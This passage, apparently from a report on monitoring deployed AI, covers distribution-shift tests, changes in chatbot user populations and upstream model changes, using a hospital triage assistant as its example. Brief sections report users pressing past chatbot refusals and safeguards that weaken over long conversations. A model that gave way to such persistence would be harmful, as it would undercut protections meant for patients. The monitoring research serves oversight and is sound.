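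Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often the index raises false alarms at different batch sizes. He drew daily batches at random from a single dataset about adults' incomes, so the underlying population never changed, and counted the days out of 30 on which the index exceeded 0.2. It did so on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 with 100, on about 12 with 150 and on fewer than 2 with 200. There were no false alarms with batches of 300 or more. The experiment used only this dataset, and the safe batch size will differ with the number of groups and variables.

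### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test replaces the rule of thumb with a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. The three most common tests suit different kinds of input.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of one ordered quantity, such as age or message length. At each value, the analyst finds the share of each sample at or below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 80% of the old users were under 65 and only 40% of the new ones are, the gap at that age is 0.4. The values don't need to be grouped first, but they must have an order. For unordered categories, such as type of complaint, analysts usually use a chi-squared test on the counts.

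Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares inputs that consist of many numbers at once. It needs a function k, called a kernel, which gives the similarity of two inputs, from 1 when they are identical down to nearly 0 when they are far apart. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the two samples come from the same distribution, an old input resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the labels "old" and "new" and counts how often the shuffled data give a discrepancy as large as the real one. The kernel determines which differences between the samples affect the result.

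The third method is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The analyst trains it on half of each sample and tests it on the other half. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. If the classifier gets 120 out of 200 right, guessing would do at least that well only about 3 times in 1,000. This method needs enough data to train on, but it ranks the inputs by how typical they are of the new sample, so a clinician can read the top 20 and see what has changed.

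The simplest test, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, did best in Singh's experiment. When he added up to 20 years to people's ages, it raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days, while a classifier did so on up to 46%. MMD with its default kernel detected almost nothing, probably because changing one variable out of 14 barely alters the overall similarity of two records.

In *Failing Loudly*, the standard comparison of detection methods for complex inputs, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered two sets of small images in many ways, for example by adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing most of one class. They then tried to detect the changes with different combinations of representations and statistical tests. The best representation overall was the set of probabilities that the image classifier assigned to the classes. With a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each probability, it detected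 47% of the shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new detected 21% and 67%.

Detection rates varied widely around those averages. With 100 images, the best method found 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, the method found it 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. A hospital with a few hundred conversations a week should therefore expect to notice a large influx of new patients quickly, but a small one slowly or not at all.

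### Free text

A patient's message has no natural groups or order. The hospital can assign each message a complaint code and calculate the index on the codes, but the index will then detect only changes that the codes capture. If patients start to paste in test results, or to describe their children's symptoms instead of their own, the share of messages with each code may stay the same.

The usual alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers, often hundreds, that a language model produces for a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. MMD and the classifier test then work as before, with the embedding in place of the message. Both compare whole windows rather than single messages. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) makes this point about people who try to copy a language model by sending it many questions, each of which looks plausible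 alone. Similarly, 100 messages about rashes in a week may be unusual for the triage assistant, even though any one of them would be ordinary.

Embeddings bring two difficulties. First, tests need more data and detect less when there are many dimensions, as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Second, the embedding model can change too. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines safety classifiers that read a language model's embeddings, and points out that systems usually assume these embeddings stay stable when someone updates the model. A shift monitor relies on the same assumption. If the supplier replaces the embedding model, every new message may look different from the reference sample even though patients write as they did before. The hospital should keep a fixed copy of the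 embedding model, or embed the reference messages again after each update.

### False alarms from repeated testing

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the hospital runs it on a fresh batch every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. With 20 such tests a day, it would average one false alarm a day. False alarms are expensive when they lead to action. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) gives the examples of a factory that stops its production line and a lender that refuses loans. Staff who see many false alarms also learn to ignore alarms.

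The traditional remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 30 tests, each p-value would have to be below 0.17%. The stricter threshold makes real changes harder to detect, and a monitor that runs indefinitely has no final number of tests to divide by. Singh credits the correction with a large reduction in false alarms, but the counts in his tables are identical with and without it, so his experiment doesn't support that claim.

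Bigger batches don't solve the problem either. An ordinary test requires the analyst to fix the sample size in advance, when nobody knows how much data it will take to detect an unknown shift (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*). An analyst who finds nothing, collects more data and tests again has to correct for having tested more than once.

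### Sequential tests

Sequential tests allow the hospital to look at the evidence after every user for as long as it likes. The easiest way to understand them is as gambling. Imagine someone who starts with $1 and, before each user arrives, bets that the user will be 65 or over. Each older user multiplies the gambler's money by 1.6 and each younger one by 0.8. If exactly 25% of users are 65 or over, the average factor is

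0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1

With fewer older users it is below 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain as long as the register's limit holds. If the gambler gets rich anyway, the limit has probably been broken.

Statisticians call the gambler's money an e-value, a quantity that can't be negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the assumption under test is true. When the game is exactly fair, the record of the money over time is a test martingale. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) state in *WATCH* that, if the assumption is true, the chance that the money ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. If the hospital raises an alarm at $100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole life of the system, however often anyone looks.

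If the share of older users is 60% from the start, the gambler will reach $100 after about 25 users. If it is 30%, the money will usually shrink, because factors of 1.6 and 0.8 amount to a bet that the share is 40%. Factors of 1.2 and 0.93 would suit a share of 30%, but reaching $100 would take roughly 700 users. The hospital can use both pairs of factors by giving two gamblers 50 cents each, one for each pair, and watching their total. They still can't expect to make a profit while the limit holds.

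A long quiet period delays the alarm. After 1,000 users of whom 20% are older, the first gambler has almost nothing left, so if the share then jumps to 60%, the alarm will take about 460 more users instead of 25. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure avoids this by starting a new gambler with $1 at every user and adding up everyone's money. Its guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will eventually occur, but if the alarm goes off at a total of c dollars, the average wait for a false one is at least c users. A hospital with 1,000 users a day that sets the threshold at 100,000 should have at most about one false alarm every 100 days on average.

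For data more complicated than an age group, Prinster and colleagues score how unusual each new observation is and rank it among earlier ones. When nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the gambler bets that unusual observations will become more common. In their main monitor, the score is the model's error, so the monitor needs the correct answers. On three datasets, with the chance of a false alarm held at 1%, this monitor detected a harmful shift after 115 to 192 observations on average. An earlier sequential method that tracked the error rate directly needed 475 to 813. Most of the advantage disappeared when both methods used the weaker guarantee about the average wait. On one dataset they were then about equally fast, and on another the new method needed 143 observations and the earlier one 193.

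The monitor also adjusts for mild covariate shift by giving more weight to earlier observations that resemble the new inputs. In a test on medical spending data, the mix of people changed after the 500th observation, but the model's prediction intervals stayed as reliable as before. Only the version without this adjustment raised an alarm.

Betting is harder with free text because nobody knows in advance what to bet on. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the bet as data arrive. At each step, the software uses the messages so far to estimate when a change happened and trains a classifier to separate the messages before that point from those after it. It then bets that the next message will look like the later ones, and settles the bet by comparing that message's score with the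 average score in a sample of original messages. The bets stay fair because the software chooses each one before it reads the next message. The guarantee on false alarms holds only as the original sample becomes very large, but in the experiments 30 texts were enough to keep false alarms at the intended rate.

Zhou and colleagues tried three representations of the text: an embedding, a set of features that a second network extracted from it, and the answers to yes-or-no questions that a language model proposed. In a stream of restaurant reviews, they raised the share mentioning ambiance from 52% to 88%. The version with questions detected the change fastest, and it found the right question without being given it. A fixed monitor that already looked for texts about ambiance was surprisingly slow, because the few sample sentences it relied on were a poor guide to where such reviews lie among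 the embeddings.

They also monitored a real system at the University of California, San Francisco, where AI drafts clinical notes and doctors correct them. The data covered the 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. The update set off the alarm even though it was an improvement. Embeddings detected it faster this time because it had changed the notes as a whole. But the hospital's staff found the questions more useful because they showed what had changed. Doctors were now spending less effort restructuring notes and deleting redundant text.

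### Detectors for harmful shifts

Some recent methods try to ignore such changes and respond only to harmful ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's expected loss too far above its original level. Measuring that loss requires correct answers, so a detector without them needs a substitute.

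Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the errors of the first. They choose a cut-off above which an input counts as likely to produce a large error, track the share of inputs above it and raise an alarm when that share has clearly risen. The second model can be useful without being accurate, since in their experiments it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors but flagged between 40% and 90% of the inputs with large errors. False positives usually made up less than a quarter of the flagged inputs but sometimes reached 40%. The control of false alarms assumes that inputs which look difficult but cause no error do not become more common. The method suits a system like the triage assistant, which is known to do worse with older patients, because an influx of them would raise the predicted error while an influx of younger patients would not.

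Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement instead. Their method, D3M, generates many variants of the deployed model that fit the training data about equally well. On familiar inputs the variants mostly agree with the original. The method records how much they disagree on held-out familiar data and raises an alarm when disagreement on new inputs is unusually high. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with several others, including Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that has to retrain models during monitoring and needs the original training data. They used three shifts that were known to reduce accuracy: heart patients at different hospitals, a newly collected version of a standard image set (CIFAR-10.1), and tissue slides from different hospitals. From 50 inputs, the methods detected the shift this often:

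| | Heart patients | New images | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier, old against new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

No method was best on all three datasets. The test level was 10%, so a method that ignored the data would raise an alarm 10% of the time. On the new images, MMD and the classifier raised alarms no more often than that, although the deployed model had become less accurate. But the classifier was easily the best on the heart patient data, where D3M's results varied widely between runs.

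Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths among hospital patients, then tracked its accuracy in half-year periods. Accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, while other methods raised more. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy dropped and all the methods detected the change.

### What the inputs cannot show

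No method that uses only inputs can detect pure concept shift. If a new clinical guideline changes the right advice for a fever and a stiff neck, patients still send the same messages. A test at the 5% level will therefore raise an alarm 5% of the time, whether the hospital collects 100 messages or a million. Error predictors and disagreement between models have the same weakness because they rely on the messages and what the models learned earlier.

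Prinster and colleagues demonstrated this with a second monitor that received only the inputs. When they changed the relation between inputs and correct answers, the main monitor raised an alarm and the second did not. They therefore diagnose probable concept shift when errors have risen but the inputs look the same. Many real changes also alter the inputs. A new disease, for example, usually brings more messages about its symptoms, which an input monitor may detect.

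The opposite mistake, an alarm about a harmless change, is also common. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly statistically significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which made no practical difference to the classifier. With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and with 100,000 customers in each sample the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%. A shift can even be a sign of success. If the triage assistant persuades people to seek help earlier, later messages will describe milder symptoms.

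An alarm about the inputs is therefore a reason to investigate, and the easiest way is to have someone label a few well-chosen cases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest taking the inputs that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, finding the correct answers and checking the model on those. In their experiments this needed a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as there were inputs. The hospital could give a clinician the 50 messages that look least like the test conversations. Because these messages are chosen for being unusual, their error rate would not be the rate for all users, but a high rate would show that the new messages are a problem. The absence of an alarm is no evidence against concept shift, so the hospital also needs to label a random sample of conversations at regular intervals, even in months without an alarm.

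## Tracking who uses the system and how

Monitoring only the messages can't show whether a change in them comes from new patients or from existing patients writing differently. It also misses changes that don't appear in the messages. For example, a patient who used to phone a doctor regardless of the triage assistant's advice may stop after a few good answers.

The hospital therefore has three changes to track: new people start using the assistant, existing users change their habits, and users come to expect more of the assistant or rely on it more. Each calls for a different response. If the test included nobody like the new users, the hospital needs new test conversations. If a redesigned screen changed existing users' habits, the hospital can change the screen back. If patients rely on the assistant more, each wrong answer does more harm, and an error rate of 3.2% may no longer be low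 enough.

### Newcomers and habits

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied the use of Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot, from April to September 2024, and separated the effect of new users from changes in people's habits. They left out everyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most people in the data were new when they first appeared. They tracked overall use with a sample of about 1,000 conversations from each day, 175,061 in total. In a second sample, they followed 11,905 people through all their conversations. Most people use a chatbot on only a few days, so to get enough heavy users they drew about 250 people who had used Copilot on one day, 250 on two days, and so on up to 50 days or more. A language model then labelled the purpose and subject of each conversation.

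In the daily samples, information lookup, meaning simple factual questions, fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. Information gathering, which is closer to research, rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and text generation from 6.1% to 11.6%. These changes could mean that people had learned to use Copilot for harder tasks.

The individual histories mostly refute this. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last and found little change. For instance, people's sentences became 6% to 10% more complex, about a third of the change in the population. Those who used Copilot on ten days or fewer showed no significant change in what they used it for. The population had changed mainly because people who arrived later behaved differently from the start. Heavy users also differed from light users in their earliest conversations, so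 practice doesn't explain most of that difference either.

These are averages, so if some people moved towards research while others moved away, the changes would cancel out. The study also covers one product, in English, over six months. It leaves out established users, so it describes only the people who started using Copilot in that period.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse pattern. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Later arrivals used ChatGPT less for work, but most of the rise occurred within groups of people who had signed up at the same time. Both studies can be right, since they cover different products, periods and kinds of behaviour. Hicke and Tomlinson followed individuals, whereas Chatterji and colleagues followed everyone who signed up in a given quarter.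 Such a group's share of work messages can fall without anyone changing their habits, if the people who use ChatGPT most for work move to company accounts, which the study excludes.

A similar caution applies to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of tasks is cumulative and can't fall, so its growth is compatible with Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that Copilot users covered 10% to 30% fewer purposes and subjects late in their histories than early on.

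The hospital can't assume that either pattern holds for its patients, but it can split a change in its own figures into parts. Suppose it tracks the share of conversations in which someone asks on behalf of another person, such as a child. Let M be that share among all users, E the share among existing users who stay, and N the share among newcomers. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after, and w is the newcomers' share of later conversations. Then

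M₁ − M₀ = (1 − w)(E₁ − E₀) + w(N₁ − M₀) + (1 − w)(E₀ − M₀)

The terms on the right give the effects of changed habits, arrivals and departures, in that order. Suppose the share was 10% in January overall, and 8% among the people who would stay. By June, the share was 9% among those people and 30% among newcomers, who accounted for 40% of conversations, so the overall share was 17.4%. Newcomers raised the share by 8.0 points and changed habits raised it by 0.6, while departures lowered it by 1.2, for a net rise of 7.4 points. If the hospital had ignored departures and compared the 9% in June with the 10% in January, it would have wrongly concluded that existing users were asking for other people less often, although their share had risen from 8% to 9%.

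### How far a user population can move

ChatGPT's early users were a poor guide to its later ones. Chatterji and colleagues inferred gender from first names and estimated that about 80% of active users had typically masculine names in the first months after the November 2022 launch, falling to 48% by June 2025. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), users with typically feminine names are now the majority, and people over 35 send a growing share of messages. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

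OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, reports more than 1 billion users. Over the previous year, the share of messages from people over 35 rose by about 5 percentage points overall and by more than 10 in France and Czechia. Images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. The latest update, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) of 26 October, extends the breakdowns by age, name and topic to September 2026.

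If the triage assistant's share of users aged 65 or over also rose by 5 points a year, it would go from 20% to the register's limit of 25% in one year. There are reasons to expect new users. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites surveys in which 40% of the British public had used a language model in 2025 and 58% in 2026, although different organisations ran them. People may also be turning to chatbots more for health. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on an online forum about ChatGPT, found that mentions of particular applications became less frequent overall, while mentions of medical conditions and diagnoses became more frequent. But what people discuss on a forum may differ from how they use chatbots.

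### Public conversation data and heavy users

Few developers can see a large company's conversation logs, so many build tests from public ones. A popular source is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, in return for permission to publish the conversations. Researchers have used it to build benchmarks and train models. Hicke and Tomlinson compared it with Copilot and found that WildChat greatly over-represents heavy users. The table shows the share of conversations on some subjects.

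| Subject | Copilot, active 1–10 days | Copilot, active 26 days or more | WildChat, active 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

On most of these subjects, even WildChat's light users differ more from Copilot's light users than Copilot's heavy users do. In the full WildChat dataset, 39% of conversations begin with a long passage that at least 99 others share, which suggests that software sent them. Hicke and Tomlinson left out conversations from September 2024 onwards, when most of this traffic arrived, and the difference from Copilot remained.

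A test built on WildChat therefore gives too much weight to programmers and experienced prompt writers. If the hospital drew test cases from WildChat's health conversations, those cases might well be clearer and more detailed than its patients' messages, which would make the assistant look safer than it is.

Still, WildChat is a better guide to some failures than this comparison suggests. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. They measured how often 19 kinds of bad behaviour occurred and compared the rates with those in OpenAI's own recent traffic. For three of the models, the WildChat-based predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old. The predictions were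 far worse for behaviour involving tool use and long tasks, which WildChat hardly contains.

A developer whose estimates are off by a factor of three can still tell a failure that happens once in 100 conversations from one that happens once in 10,000. But that error is too large for a criterion like the triage assistant's, because a true rate of 3.2% could appear as anything from about 1% to 10%.

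### Rising expectations

Users may complain more about a system even when it hasn't changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The study covers only the 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, in which both models were fixed versions. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%.

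Part of the rise came from people who had voted before. Chen and colleagues followed the same voters over time and found an increase of 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also stricter from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. The trend was still 1.57 points after adjustment for the language, content, difficulty and length of the conversations, so harder questions don't seem to be the reason. The website identified voters by internet address, so some voters counted as one person may be several people. The adjustment also relied on labels for the prompts, and people may have changed their questions in ways the labels don't capture.

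Patients may rate the triage assistant lower than they did a year ago even if it hasn't become worse. To check whether this has happened, the hospital could show today's patients some saved conversations from the original test, mixed with new ones. If ratings have fallen equally for both, patients' standards have risen. Chen and colleagues did something similar. They used votes on other fixed models to estimate the general drift, and this reduced the average trend for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

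The same behaviour by a system can also have different effects on different people. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how often users give up after a chatbot refuses a request. Because a model's replies depend partly on chance, it sometimes refuses one request and grants an almost identical one. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment and compared how often people sent another message in each case. For one fixed snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a refusal made people less likely to send another message, by 7.6 percentage points in ordinary WildChat traffic and by 2.9 in a pool with extra risky requests. The model was identical, so the difference must come from the users or their requests, but the comparison can't fully separate the two because both differ between the pools.

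Some users tried to get around refusals. Among people in the risky pool who used an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. An approval may assume that users will accept a refusal, and this assumption weakens as more persistent users arrive. In the hospital's case, the assistant might decline to recommend drug doses and refer patients to a pharmacist. The hospital would need to know how many patients give up, how many call the pharmacist and how many keep asking until they get a dose. Kireyev recommends repeating the measurement regularly, for example every quarter, and warns against applying these figures to ordinary consumer products, since WildChat's users tend to be enthusiasts and testers.

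### Reliance and misunderstanding

A system can give good answers in tests and still fail to help the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what the problem might be and where to seek care. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and were no better than the control group at either task.

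The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But any medical chatbot still relies on the assumption the experiment identified, that patients report what matters and understand the reply. The triage assistant was tested on past conversations, which is better than testing it on written case descriptions, but clinicians scored the advice and not what patients did next. If a patient reads "see a doctor today" as "see a doctor if it gets worse", the test still counts a success. The hospital should therefore phone a sample of patients to ask what they understood and what they did.

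People who work alongside a system can also become less able to work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of cases in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients examined without the software, may account for some of the fall. If doctors did lose skill, an approval that relies on them to take over when the software fails provides less protection than it appears to.

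The triage assistant's approval likewise relies on nurses to correct the advice for about 29 of every 32 under-triaged patients. If nurses come to trust the assistant and accept its rating in half of those 29 cases, about 18 of the 32 patients would be left with wrong advice instead of 3. The register would not show this, because it records only how quickly nurses phone.

To detect this, the hospital could hide the assistant's rating in a random one in 20 calls until the nurse has recorded a judgement. Suppose nurses choose a more urgent level than the assistant in 6% of calls when they can't see the rating, but in only 3% when they can. Seeing the rating then seems to prevent half of these disagreements. The nurse will be wrong in some of them, so a senior clinician should review a sample.

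### Long conversations and minors

Many tests of chatbots use short conversations. In Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat sample, about two thirds of conversations had at most two user messages. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

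A system approved on short conversations can therefore become less safe if people start having longer ones. On Copilot, the average number of user messages per conversation grew about 1.5-fold in six months. The register's rule that a nurse takes over after 20 messages guards against this, but it adds to the nurses' workload. If 5% of 1,000 daily conversations reach the limit, nurses get 50 more patients a day and may fall behind with their follow-up calls. Patients can also reset the count by starting a new conversation, so the hospital should count each person's daily messages as well.

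Users can also break an approval's assumptions about age without anyone noticing. Suppose the hospital approved the assistant for adults and asks users to tick a box confirming that they are 18. The hospital will then count a 15-year-old who ticks it as an adult. OpenAI's published figures have the same weakness. They exclude people who state an age under 18, and the age breakdown covers only people who stated an age, so it can't show how many minors use ChatGPT. With a medical system, the patient may be a child even when the user is an adult, as when a parent asks about a baby, so the hospital also has to ask whose symptoms the message describes.

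### Counting people in fixed groups

The simplest way to track a user population is to divide it into strata, which are groups whose definitions stay the same from month to month. OpenAI uses six age bands, from 18–24 to 65 and over. The hospital could use the patient's age band, the language of the conversation, whether the user is new, and whether the user is asking for someone else. Six age bands, three languages and the two yes-or-no features make 72 combinations. At 30,000 conversations a month, each combination would average about 417 conversations, but many would have almost none. The hospital would do better to combine features only where the safety case depends on the combination, and to count the rest separately.

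The hospital should count people as well as conversations. If 90 patients use the assistant once each and 10 use it 20 times each, those 10 people produce 69% of the conversations, so a change in their habits could look like a change in the whole population.

Self-reported ages are easy to collect but unreliable, partly because some people don't answer. Suppose 25% of users are 65 or over, and 40% of them skip the question, compared with 20% of younger users. Only 20% of those who answer would be 65 or over, so the register would show the same age mix as in the test even though the true share had already reached its limit. The hospital could check this against the birth dates of users who later attend its clinics as patients, although they won't be typical of all users.

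Inferring traits that people haven't stated adds further errors. OpenAI classifies a first name as masculine or feminine only if more than 95% of people with that name have that gender, which leaves many people out. OpenAI also estimates location from internet addresses, and its *Download data and methodology* cautions that these estimates can be wrong for people who use mobile networks or software that hides their location.

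Reporting on small groups can compromise privacy because a reader may recognise someone in them. Chatterji and colleagues didn't report occupational or educational groups of fewer than 100 users, and Hicke and Tomlinson reported only figures that cover more than 200. Such a rule can hide the group that a monitor is meant to detect. The register allows at most 0.5% of conversations in languages other than English, which is 150 a month, and a minimum of 200 would suppress that number. The hospital could pool two months of data, which would delay any warning, or let one named employee see the small counts and report only whether the limit has been exceeded.

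### Telling newcomers from existing users

To separate newcomers from existing users, the hospital has to recognise people when they return. Hicke and Tomlinson used account logins and cookies, small files that a website stores on a user's device. For WildChat they had only scrambled internet addresses, which can merge a family into one user or split one person into several. A patient who buys a new phone looks like a newcomer, so the hospital would overestimate the number of new people and might attribute a change in existing users' habits to them.

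Accounts are more accurate, but they tie health questions to a name, so some patients may avoid the assistant or leave out embarrassing symptoms. As a compromise, the hospital could store a random code on each device, along with the month of first use and the number of conversations so far. It could then compare people who started in different months without keeping anyone's messages. To track the habits of existing users, it would need slightly more data, such as a label for the purpose of each conversation, and even a list of labels can reveal an illness.

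### Classifying conversations without reading them

Most of what the hospital wants to know about how people use the assistant is in the text of their messages. Chatterji and colleagues analysed such text without any researcher reading it. Software first removes names and other identifying details. A language model then assigns each message to a category from a fixed list, and the researchers see only the categories. For the figures it publishes regularly, OpenAI also adds random noise to the counts, which limits what anyone can learn from them about a single message. This guarantee applies to each message separately, so it gives weaker protection to someone who has sent hundreds.

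Some labels are much less reliable than others. In earlier tests of the kind of labels that Hicke and Tomlinson used, a language model agreed moderately well or better with people about the purpose and subject of a conversation. It was much harder to judge whether a chatbot had completed the user's task. The two researchers labelled 300 conversations and agreed with each other on only 62%. The model often marked a conversation as incomplete when there was no task to complete, such as when the user had only written "Hi". OpenAI checked its classifiers against human judgement on WildChat, so they may be less accurate for people who write differently from WildChat's users.

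A fixed list also hides uses that its designers didn't foresee. A different study with a similar title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. When the researchers let topics emerge from the data, they found local uses, such as religion and ways to earn money online, that a standard list had grouped under general categories. Conversations that combined a personal disclosure with a practical request had grown to a fifth or more of the total, and they were less often in the country's main language. Patients using the triage assistant may therefore switch languages when they disclose something serious. The hospital should include an "other" category and have a clinician read a sample of it, with the patients' consent.

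OpenAI's classifiers read a message together with at most ten earlier ones, which is enough to identify a topic but not to detect that safeguards have weakened over 100 messages. The data also leave out deleted conversations and people who don't allow OpenAI to train on their messages. If patients tend to delete their most sensitive conversations, the hospital's figures would understate those uses. Although no person reads the messages, software still processes intimate health information, so patients should know about it and be able to refuse.

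### Estimating age

Because people can lie about their age, some companies estimate it. OpenAI announced in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would infer from how people used ChatGPT whether they were under 18, and would treat them as minors when in doubt. Adults would have ways to prove their age.

When few users are minors, most of the users an age estimator flags can be adults, just as most of the assistant's alarms can be false when urgent cases are rare. Suppose 4% of the triage assistant's users are minors, and the estimator flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. Among 10,000 users, it flags 360 of the 400 minors and 480 of the 9,600 adults. It misses 40 minors, and more than half of the users it flags are adults, who may have to show an identity document or a photo of their face to get medical advice. In an emergency, this check could do more harm than the error it prevents,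 so the assistant should give urgent advice first and ask about age afterwards.

If the hospital only wants to know the share of minors, it doesn't have to decide about any individual. With π for the share of minors and f for the share of users flagged,

f = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π), so π = (f − 0.05) / 0.85

Here f is 8.4%, and the formula gives the correct 4%. The same correction works for a label such as "asks about a child", once someone has measured how often the classifier is wrong in each direction. But these error rates can change when the users change. If the estimator flags 7% of adults as minors because more adults now write like teenagers, f rises to 10.3% and the formula gives 6.3% minors, although the true share is still 4%. The hospital therefore needs to recheck the estimator periodically on people whose age it knows, and for minors this means asking families for sensitive data.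 The hospital could instead test the assistant on teenagers' symptoms and extend the approval to them, and their exact number would then matter much less.

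## Tracking changes in upstream models, data and tools

When a supplier replaces the language model behind the triage assistant, the patients and their messages stay the same. A monitor that covers only inputs and users won't detect the change, even though the assistant's advice may be quite different. The hospital therefore also has to track the components it relies on that someone else can change. The table lists the main ones, with an invented example of a change to each.

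| Component | Possible change | How it shows | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model | The supplier updates it | New version number, or different answers to the same questions | The supplier, which may not announce every update |
| System prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) | Someone adds a line asking for shorter replies | Shorter replies, fewer follow-up questions | Whoever edited it |
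| Safety filters | The supplier blocks more medical questions | More refusals | The supplier, and users if they get a notice |
| Retrieval sources | A publisher revises a guideline | The page differs from the reviewed copy | The publisher and its subscribers |
| Record system | The hospital buys new software | Fields are suddenly empty | The IT department |
| Sensors | Patients buy a thermometer that reads half a degree low | Fewer fevers among users of that brand | Probably nobody |
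| Tools | The booking software gains a function for cancelling appointments | New kinds of action in the log | The software's maker |
| Computing budget | The supplier lowers the default amount of reasoning | Faster and perhaps worse answers | The supplier, and sometimes its customers |

In nearly every row somebody knows about the change, but it is rarely the person responsible for the approval.

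### Record systems

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how much a change of record system can harm a model's predictions. They trained models on 21,877 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital to predict, from a patient's first 24 hours, whether the patient would die there. In 2008 the hospital had switched to software that gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from code 211 to code 220045. Staff still measured heart rate, but a model that relied on code 211 no longer received the data.

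The models' score was the probability that a patient who died had received a higher risk estimate than one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the worst case the switch lowered the score by 0.29, enough to take a model from 0.85 to 0.56. Most models did not recover quickly even when retrained every year on all earlier records. When experts instead grouped the 181 measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed the same input, the score fell by only 0.06.

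Earlier researchers missed the problem because the public version of these records hides the year of treatment. They mixed all the years together, so their models learned both sets of codes before the test.

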